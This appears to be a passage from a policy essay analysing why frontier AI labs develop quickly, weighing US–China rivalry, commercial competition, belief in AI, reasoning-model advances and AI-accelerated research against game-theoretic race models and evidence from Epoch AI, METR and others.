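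Events in China followed a similar order. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, when the Communist Party reasserted control over technology companies, followed by a looser "Catch-Up Era". ChatGPT appeared as the crackdown was ending. A source told AI Under Heaven, for *The Imitation Trap*, that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. In that account, DeepSeek turned to language models because of an American product rather than an instruction from Beijing.

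For engineers in Western labs, too, the nearest rivals seem to be domestic. In an older interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, a researcher on Chinese AI guessed that the average DeepMind engineer doesn't wake up thinking about Baidu's or Alibaba's test results, and that the main competition is Anthropic and OpenAI. He said Chinese engineers were anxious to catch up with the United States.

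It is easier to show that the government permits rapid development. In September 2026 the heads of several competing labs supported a coordinated slowdown, and Trump called their concerns "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Sacks has a point, since no American law obliges a lab to develop AI quickly. But the labs were asking for a common rule, which only a government can impose. The government's refusal removes the way of slowing down that labs say they would use and leaves in place whatever makes them hurry, but it doesn't make any lab want speed.

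The Chinese and US governments have both shown that they can hold AI companies back. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a podcast transcript from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan recalls that Chinese companies delayed models by three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Despite its talk of dominance, the Trump administration took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline in 2026 over security concerns. These interventions affected the release of models but did not necessarily slow their development.

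### China as an argument against rules

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the US–China "arms race" is largely a lobbying tool for companies. It says people acting for the industry have invoked the race since the mid-2010s to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, companies have also used it to seek government help. OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government didn't support it enough, and presented the right to train on copyrighted work as a matter of national security. If AI Now is right, national rivalry is partly a cover for the pursuit of profit.

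One reply is that the national-security argument also hurts companies. AI Now itself calls it a double-edged sword, because export controls have closed a huge market to the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-centre company Oracle. Anthropic has used the argument to ask for tighter controls, warning that authoritarian regimes could otherwise shape the rules for AI. Its request is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, since a lab that buys chips loses little when Chinese competitors can't buy them.

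A better reply is that in September 2026 the labs' leaders asked for oversight and the president cited China in refusing, so the China argument no longer served only the companies that had promoted it. Also, AI Now's examples concern bills on privacy, antitrust and accountability. Defeating them protected profits and perhaps access to data, but none of the bills would have limited how fast a lab could develop its models.

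An argument can shape policy even when the people making it are sincere. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also published by ChinaTalk, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that in practice the preferred lead is always a larger one.

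A country that responds to the gap between itself and its rival should ease off once it is far enough ahead, as in the stable version of Richardson's arms-race model. Without a figure for "far enough", it has no set point at which to do so. American officials have used opposite evidence to argue against restraint. Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Sacks cited China's progress as a reason not to regulate after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

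Qian also finds that many supposed Chinese advantages matter little for frontier AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but is short of the advanced chips needed to turn that power into useful computing.

### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson accept that governments believe they are in a race, but argue that the belief is mistaken. Unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, military AI has no end point. Capabilities keep accumulating, and a lead brings only a temporary advantage unless the leader uses it to conquer or permanently disable its rival.

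A lead is also hard to keep because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 quiet, but the release proved that reasoning models could work, and DeepSeek had its own, R1, four months later. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success persuades others that they can do it too. A fast leader may therefore speed up its rivals.

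Arbel and Tokson doubt that any company or country can hold the economic prize for long, because customers switch easily between models and many care more about cost than about having the best one.

These points weaken the claim that the United States must win whatever the consequences. Arbel and Tokson say that a lead is still worth having at the margin. The advantage might also last if AI systems start improving themselves at an exponential rate, but they doubt that this will happen, because returns normally diminish and hardware and electricity are limited. On superintelligence, they concede that the strategic gains could be enormous but argue that building it before anyone can make it safe would be reckless.

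The race could be misguided and still have an effect. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor can be self-fulfilling, because each country's investment alarms the other and gives it a reason to invest more. But they also expect that, without race policy, normal commercial competition would continue and development "would not stall", with more time for testing.

### Two countries and one prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, work out when being first is valuable enough to make two countries race. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives up some safety work, without knowing the other's choice. One of them will certainly reach AGI first. The payoffs are

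- *A* for the country that gets there first
- *B* for the other country, which can still adopt the technology
- a loss of *c* for both countries if either accelerates, to cover misuse, loss of control or war

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

Suppose that the rival stays at the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, so it accelerates if

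(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If this inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the game is an assurance game, which RAND calls a coordination game, and it is also stable for both to go slowly.

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, accelerating is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is 10 and an assurance game if it is 30.

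If the rival accelerates, matching it is again worth 16, and this time doing so adds no danger, because the rival has already brought the danger on both. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racing rival, however terrible *c* is. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If it added further harm greater than 16, the country should stay slow even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. They also assume that both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks.

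The value of *B* is especially important. If the second country can copy the first, it loses little by coming second. With *B* at 80 instead of 20, accelerating is worth only 4, and a shared cost of 10 is enough to make restraint stable. Leaks of the kind that Arbel and Tokson describe therefore give states less reason to race, if governments notice.

In a longer version, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and countries earn income from AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, *C* a country's income per round when both stay at the baseline, and *F* its income when it accelerates alone. If each country keeps to its first choice, both staying slow is stable when

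((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With the original numbers and a cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the slow path must earn at least 0.67 more per round than the fast one. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 6 more per round. But the labs' recent revenue suggests that faster development earns more in the meantime. If so, *C* − *F* is negative, and the interim income makes restraint harder.

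The model can't be used as evidence that states set the pace, because that is one of its assumptions. In the model, each country guides its companies' choices and can always speed up development by moving resources away from safety. This assumption fits a national project better than it fits the United States in 2026, where companies set their own pace and fund development mostly with private money.

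### If the United States slowed down

The national-security explanation relies on the claim that an American slowdown would hand China the lead. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his conclusion that "every month counts". This reasoning assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's.

ChinaTalk tested that assumption in December 2026. It estimated that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The first estimate is based on Epoch AI's comparison of models by release date, in which the Chinese lag has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The true lag may be about two months longer, because American labs often delay releasing their best models while Chinese labs tend to release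 theirs quickly.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In IFP's calculation, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, IFP then estimates that the Chinese labs win back about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

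ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit is somewhat larger and prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. A lab a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, copy proven methods, and pick up ideas from researchers or spies.

Other estimates point the same way. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But it is uncertain how many months of lead a given advantage in computing power provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the lead IFP estimates for a larger advantage.

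IFP's figures suggest that the United States could give up a lot of computing power without losing its lead. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally to the 13-month lead, each adds a little over three months. American labs that used only half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of that lead.

If American labs kept developing models but released them six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. In ChinaTalk's view, the gap between them might hardly change.

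A complete American halt would be riskier. If Chinese labs could keep up their present speed without help, they would catch up in about seven months. If they depend on drafting, they could approach today's frontier by copying, but they would have to pass it with their own resources, which are 13 to 14 months behind on these figures. That would give the United States up to about a year, provided that Chinese computing power kept growing as before. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying can close a gap but rarely leads to overtaking.

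This reasoning could fail if copied models can automate much of AI research, because a follower might then keep accelerating after the leader has stopped. Chinese labs seem to have copied leading models most in software engineering, where a model's actions are visible and tests can check its code. Software engineering is also the skill that helps most in building the next model.

A partial test began in autumn 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. In November a US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP estimates that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

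The first signs fit the idea that Chinese progress depends on American technology. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese lab Zhipu has fallen behind schedule with its next model. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Lin that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months. But Washington restricted chips at almost the same time as American labs restricted copying, so a wider gap alone wouldn't show how much of China's earlier speed came from following American models.

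## Explanations that need no rival

Chinese labs may owe part of their speed to the American models they copy. The labs at the frontier have nobody ahead of them to copy, and some of the reasons for their speed may have nothing to do with other labs. Their staff may believe in the technology so strongly that they would hurry anyway. The technology may have become easier to improve, or investors may have given the labs so much money that they can't leave it unspent. A lab with any of these reasons could move fast without pressure from rivals, who would then be trying to catch up with it.

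### Believing in AI, and believing in oneself

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, spent months in 2022 asking people who worried about AI why they didn't try to slow it down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions two motives that involve no rival. Some people hoped that advanced AI would bring long and happy lives, and didn't want to die just before it arrived. Others were drawn to the project because working out how to build a mind is so interesting. A lab full of such people would hurry even if it were the only one in the world. Because Grace collected these motives in conversation, we can't tell how common they are inside the labs.

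The founders of OpenAI mixed belief with rivalry from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That summer he described the mission as to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to The Decoder. In early 2018, in an email that OpenAI later published, Musk was still comparing OpenAI with Google. He thought that only a merger with Tesla would give it even a small chance of being a counterweight to Google.

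We can tell whether "better us than them" is a belief about AI or a form of rivalry by asking what its holder would do if the other side gave up. Someone who wants AI for its benefits would carry on, while someone who only wants to keep it out of Google's hands could relax. Altman gives the second reason in his first email and something closer to the first in his mission statement.

"Better us than them" also differs from the wish to keep up. A lab that wants to keep up is content to stay level, but a lab that thinks only it can be trusted with AI has to finish first. It has to hurry whether its rival is fast or slow, as long as the rival would get there eventually. Altman's email didn't mention that Google was speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues model this motive as enmity, the difference in value to a team between winning and seeing someone else win. Enmity requires a rival, but the rival's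 speed doesn't produce it, so a race that depends on it is not self-sustaining.

Lab leaders still describe goals that mention no competitor. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, due by March 2028, that can advance deep learning and alignment. Yet according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. A lab that wanted AI as soon as possible for its own sake would lose from a slowdown, which would delay the benefits. Their support is therefore some evidence that belief in AI's benefits is not the main driver, but it is weak evidence because the labs gave up little by offering it.

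### What changed in 2024

The second explanation is technical momentum. Labs have more computing power every year, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. This could explain why progress is fast, but it doesn't by itself explain why progress would speed up. If each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of capability, regular doublings produce steady progress. Progress speeds up only if the doublings come faster or each one adds more capability.

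Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the second kind of change. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI attributes the gain to a new kind of training rather than much more computing power. OpenAI trained o1 on chains of reasoning and used reinforcement learning to reward good ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well this fits the data. It fits eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts results that were not used to fit it. On three of the measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. More frequent releases can look like faster progress,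 so the researchers repeated the analysis in ways that remove this effect, and the conclusions held.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that labs have not trained for. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. This is the pattern one would expect from a new method, whereas a general increase in effort, of the kind stronger competition might cause, should have sped up all four. However, the fourth measure includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

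The dates do not fit neatly with reasoning models as the cause, because Epoch AI puts the change in its index at April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had edged past GPT-4 on the index at the end of February. A defender of the rivalry explanation could say that OpenAI sped up because it had finally met a serious competitor.

Two other facts weaken that reading. First, models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year, so whatever happened in spring 2024 did not speed up their progress for long, though labs' shift of people and chips to reasoning models may partly explain this. Second, the estimated date of the change is uncertain, and progress on METR's measure sped up in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared.

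New methods therefore explain the step-up better than new rivals do. Competition may still have spread the methods, since Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first. But this did not raise the frontier much at first. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's best model went from about 136 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year, the same pace as the frontier as a whole. OpenAI could have set that pace by itself, though it might not have wanted to without rivals behind it.

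Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, thinks the acceleration may be temporary. Labs initially spent very little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending very quickly for a while. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If Popst is right, the pace will fall even with as many rivals as before. The pace had not fallen two years after the first reasoning models.

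### AI that helps to build AI

Popst also points out that the 2024 step-up came at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with writing code. So AI assistance can't explain that acceleration, but it may explain the one METR found at Anthropic in 2026.

This evidence has changed quickly. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In September it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).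 In November METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

The August and November statements are compatible because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be going at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.1. AI alone could have doubled the pace, but that is near the upper end of these estimates.

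METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other labs' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. That leaves less than a year in which AI has been the main cause, which is too short to call the doubling sustained.

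METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure what might slow progress. It saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

Anthropic's staff are more enthusiastic. Those who used its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The estimates come from informal polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up by as much as one person does. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% as long, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. People are already the bottleneck in places. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic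 by June, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

A lab with no rivals could use AI in its research in the same way, and each improvement would help it make the next one. This is the best technical argument that development could keep accelerating without a race. Rivalry may even slow the process, because it gives labs a reason to keep their methods secret. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been protecting its lead or trying not to speed up a dangerous technology, but other labs learned less in either case.

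Momentum alone doesn't advance a technology. Someone has to want to use it, and someone has to decide to pursue the next step and pay for it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but as Grace recounts, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year.

### Money waiting to be spent

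AI labs have no trouble finding investors and customers. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so the sale raised about as much as 14 months of revenue at that rate.

Companies that raise money for AI are under pressure to spend it quickly. Shareholders who invested for growth may sell if they don't see any, which gives managers a reason to buy chips and hire researchers at once. This pressure can exist without a rival, and it could outlast the demand that attracted the money. According to data from Ramp, a corporate card company, its American customers' spending with Anthropic grew by only 0.5% in October. If that weakness continued, Anthropic could still fund fast development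 for some time with money it has already raised.

Having money doesn't oblige a lab to spend it. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, donors had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years (OpenAI's announcement, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, 2015). Shareholders, unlike donors, invest for profit, so the pressure on a lab to spend its capital comes from their hope of a large return. Rivalry adds to this pressure, because investors pay more for a company they expect to beat the others. Abundant capital is better seen as the means by which the commercial motive acts on a lab than as a separate cause.

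### Racing when there is no race

A belief can drive development even when it is wrong. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether the labs are racing, and whether their situation rewards racing. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively against one another at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but any of them who want to win a prize are making a mistake.

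Her other comparison is with cities that hurry to pull huge wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing its neighbours do this gives a city no reason to pull in the biggest horse it can find.

Grace had worked out the games behind this argument in 2022. Two players each choose whether to build a weapon, at a cost of 1. If only one builds, it takes everything the other owns, worth 10. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is always better. She then adds a chance that building destroys both players' property, whichever of them builds. Her example uses a 50% chance, and the other rows apply the same rules to different risks.

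| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | If the rival holds back: build, hold back | If the rival builds: build, hold back | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7, 0 | −2, −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1, 0 | −6, −10 | Copy the rival |
| 95% | −10, 0 | −10.5, −10 | Hold back |

Building is always best below 45%, and holding back is always best above 90%. In between, the players face an assurance game. The boundaries depend on the stakes, which Grace says she made up. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, the lower boundary would fall to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%, because a rival that builds has already exposed both players to the danger. A player with no rival would never build in this game, because there would be nobody to take anything from. This is a limitation of the game, since real AI also earns money and may cure diseases.

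In her 2023 article for Time, Grace argued that the best move for a lab acting alone might be to go slowly. In a normal arms race, one side can always win in theory, but in this one the winner might be the AI. She compares the labs to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might, and he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether sprinting is the better choice depends on factors such as how much safer a slower pace is, how much one lab's safety work protects the others, and how bad it is to come second.

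Grace's 2022 essay gives an example in which these factors favour caution even against an opponent that puts all its effort into capability. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a lab that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first. Working only on safety is still the lab's best choice, because half of the benefit of its safety work passes to the opponent, whose AI is then much safer. Grace claims only that the answer is less obvious than people assume, not that the model is good.

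If Grace is right, the labs are moving fast because they misunderstand the game they are in. Competition alone would not explain their speed, because the same labs with the same rivals would slow down once they understood their position. They might then need better information about the danger more than they need enforcement, since a lab that knew it was harming itself would have its own reason to stop.

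But racing can be a mistake for society without being one for the people who race. Grace concedes in Time that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal. This is the hazard externality again. Firms can also race while aware of the danger, as they do in a crowded field in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Grace's argument is strongest against labs whose leaders think the danger is very high, and weaker against those whose leaders think it is small.

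### Technologies that nobody won

Scott Alexander raises a different question from Grace's about whether racing is wise. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he asks whether there is anything to win. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but neither electricity nor the car gave one country lasting power over the others, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had the bomb or did not. Stealth bombers are more typical, since rivals without them have slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI is like the stealth bomber unless it reaches a threshold after which it improves itself extremely fast.

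People who want to win the race therefore face a dilemma. If AI is a normal technology, a country that falls behind can catch up later, but if AI might improve itself overnight, whoever reaches that point first probably won't be able to control it. Alexander complains that some people dismiss the danger because AI is ordinary, yet refuse any delay because the race is decisive.

The dilemma is more persuasive when applied to governments than to labs. Edison and Ford got rich by being early, without their countries having to win anything, and the same hope could motivate a lab however widely the technology eventually spreads. Alexander also wrote before GPT-5, and doubted that AI could improve itself quickly while computing power was the limit. METR's findings at Anthropic make gradual self-improvement harder to dismiss, though a doubling in pace is far short of one lab crossing a threshold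 overnight.

Arbel and Tokson's point that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling is also a reply to Grace and Alexander. In Grace's game with a 50% risk, building becomes the better choice once a player thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to build. A country or lab that hears its rival talk constantly about winning can easily come to believe this, and nobody in this situation is making a mistake, given what the others are doing.

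Altman's 2015 email may be a real example of a self-fulfilling belief. He thought that AI was coming whatever anyone did and that Google should not be the one to build it first, so he helped found a company that became Google's main competitor. Even if AI's arrival was not inevitable in 2015, actions like his could have made it so later.

The reply has limits, because a belief in the race can create the incentives for it only when the risk is in the middle range. Below that range the labs would build anyway, and above it they would be wrong to build even if everyone else did. In the middle range, Grace suggests holding back and talking to the opponent, although she accepts that holding back makes little sense against someone who is certain to race.

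## How the explanations could be told apart

A wish to keep up with rivals, the prospect of a prize, a government's ambitions and faith in the technology can each make a lab move fast. These explanations predict different behaviour only when something changes, such as a rival slowing down. The table gives the predicted effect of six changes on a lab's development speed. Each column assumes that one explanation fully accounts for that speed. "Race alone" means that the lab's only motive is to avoid falling far behind its rivals, and "no rival needed" covers belief in AI and technical momentum. A dagger marks a prediction that matches another in the same row.

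| What happens | Race alone | Commercial | National security | No rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest rival, from the same country, slows | Slows to match | Slows or speeds up, depending on the prize | No change † | No change † |
| The lab gains a long lead | Eases off | Presses on † | Presses on, unless foreign labs are far behind too † | Presses on † |
| The prize shrinks | No change † | Slows | No change † | No change † |
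| The government stops urging speed but sets no limit | No change † | No change † | Slows | No change † |
| Distant laggards drop out | No change † | Slows a little | No change † | No change † |
| One lab remains in the world | Slows † | Slows † | Slows † | No change |

Predictions coincide in 17 of the 24 cells, so most single observations fit several explanations. If only one cause is at work, three of the changes are enough to identify it: a long lead, a smaller prize and a government that stops urging speed. A lab that keeps its pace through all three doesn't need a rival to move fast. If either of two motives would be enough to sustain the pace, the changes have to be observed together as well as separately.

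When laggards drop out, a lab that watches only the leaders has no reason to change its pace, while one that reacts to the whole field would slow down. The leader in a patent race can also slow down once its followers give up. Under any of the explanations, the surviving labs might speed up by buying the chips and hiring the staff of the labs that dropped out.

When a rival slows down, commercial competition could lead a lab to slow down or speed up. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a slowdown by one lab raises the others' chances of winning the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But an extra month of speed also raises a lab's chance of winning by more when that chance is near one half than when it is one third, which is a reason to speed up. If *N* labs are level and one slows slightly, the others slow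 down too when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab is worth without it. That is three times for three labs and eight times for four. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize at exactly that threshold, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change the speed of the other two.

### A lab far in front

The explanations differ most when a lab has a long lead. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead and would accept falling 6 months behind. If its only aim is to keep up, it could stop all capability work for 18 months while its rivals continued at the same pace.

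A lab chasing a prize has no such comfort. In Gan's contest, a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%. The same formula gives 75% for a two-year lead and 88% for three years. The second year of lead adds almost as much as the first, so a lab that is already a year ahead still has good reason to press on, although it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. (This takes the formula outside the game it comes from, in which each lab chooses one research share at the start and never sees who is ahead.)

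A leader may also ease off because it fears a disaster, not because it is content with keeping up. In one possible equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model of two profit-seeking firms, the follower races while the leader runs to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses for this reason. What ends the pause could show the leader's motive. The profit-seeking leader may resume once safety research catches up with its models, even if its rival is still far behind. A lab that only wants to keep up would wait for the rival to come close, whatever the state of safety research.

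If a lab with a long lead keeps pressing on, that can count heavily against the claim that competition alone explains the speed of development. But it can't show which other explanation is right, since a lab that wants profit, one that serves a government and one that believes in AI would all press on. The lab must also know that it is ahead for this evidence to count, which is hard when its rivals may be hiding newer models.

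### Why the labs' records rarely decide

Labs buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same papers, hire one another's staff and hear the same news, so they can speed up together without reacting to each other. Suppose each lab's speed in a given month is the sum of a part common to all labs, such as the effect of chip supply, and an independent part of its own. If the variance of the common part is three times that of each lab's own part, the speeds of any two labs have a correlation of 0.75, even though neither reacts to the other.

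The order in which labs speed up doesn't establish whether one is chasing another. If a chipmaker always delivers to lab A two months before lab B, B will speed up two months after A every time, just as it would if it were chasing A. A researcher who leaves A for B and takes a method along has the same effect. Economists call this the reflection problem, because someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell from watching a man and his reflection which was making the other move.

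The explanations can be hard to tell apart when events overlap. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1. In the same month, President Trump repealed Biden's AI order and the Stargate data-centre venture was announced. An American lab that sped up that spring might have done so because it feared DeepSeek, expected more money, welcomed the change of policy or had learned from DeepSeek's methods.

Studies of financial markets face the same difficulty, even though share prices move every day and labs' capabilities are visible only a few times a year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the falls in share prices around R1 and around Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu, whose model had been the best with freely available weights until Kimi K3 appeared, fell by 35.1%. But both periods contained so much other news that the paper does not try to isolate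 the effect of either release, and it warns against treating the falls even as upper limits on that effect. It adds that R1 seemed to show that a lab could train and run a strong model cheaply, which was news about the technology, while Kimi K3 carried no comparable claim. A lab can therefore learn two things from a rival's launch, that someone is close behind and that a cheaper method works, and only a response to the first would be a race.

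News of a model can arrive before its release date. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which tracks US bond yields around model releases, found some sign of movement in the seven business days beforehand. Many of the periods it studied also overlapped because labs release models so often.

The labs' own explanations can't settle the question, because a lab gives different explanations to different audiences. A company has reason to emphasize a race when it wants a rule that binds all labs, customer demand when it sells shares, China when it opposes a regulation, and the good AI will do when it recruits researchers. It can say all of this in one year and may sincerely believe it. Private documents are better evidence, but they have audiences too. In a private 2015 email to Elon Musk about developing AI before Google did, Sam Altman was also proposing a project that Musk could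 fund.

### What a better test would need

The first requirement is an event that delays only one lab. A data centre fire, a court order or a failed chip delivery could hold a lab back for months without otherwise affecting its rivals. If the rivals then slow down, they were reacting to that lab. This test works only if they know about the delay and the affected lab does not sell them its spare chips.

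Suppose that three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, and a shock cuts one lab's share to 10%. In Gan's model, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 46%. By the model's formula for arrival dates, they would finish an 18-month takeoff period about half a month late, while the affected lab would finish about ten months late. Even if the affected lab nearly stopped, its rivals would be only about two months late. Labs that only wanted to stay level could accept most of the affected lab's ten-month delay themselves. The two explanations therefore predict very different delays, but the commercial effect is so small that a study could easily miss it and wrongly conclude that the labs ignore one another.

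Release dates can't reveal a delay of half a month, so the test also needs dated internal milestones: when a lab commits to a training run, when the run starts, and when an internal model first passes a fixed test. Suppose that lab A finishes a model in March and releases it in September, three months after lab B releases a similar one. The release dates would suggest that A was responding to B. The internal dates would show that A had the capability before B's launch, which can therefore have affected only how quickly A released its model. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic show that an outside evaluator can collect such data, but a comparison needs the same milestones from several labs. An evaluator could keep them confidential and publish only the timing of the responses.

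Finally, a study has to separate research compute from the compute that serves customers. If a lab doubles its chips from 100 to 200 units, but the part it uses for research grows only from 50 to 60, its spending would suggest that development is twice as fast, even though research compute has grown by only 20%. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of development at a given level of capability, so a 20% increase would make development about 10% faster.

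How labs divide their chips between research and serving customers is also a clue to their motive. Rising demand leads labs to use more chips to serve customers, whereas fear of a rival should lead them to put more into research, even at the customers' expense. The two uses can't be separated perfectly, because labs now use their own models for research, and the same chips can answer questions from customers and researchers.

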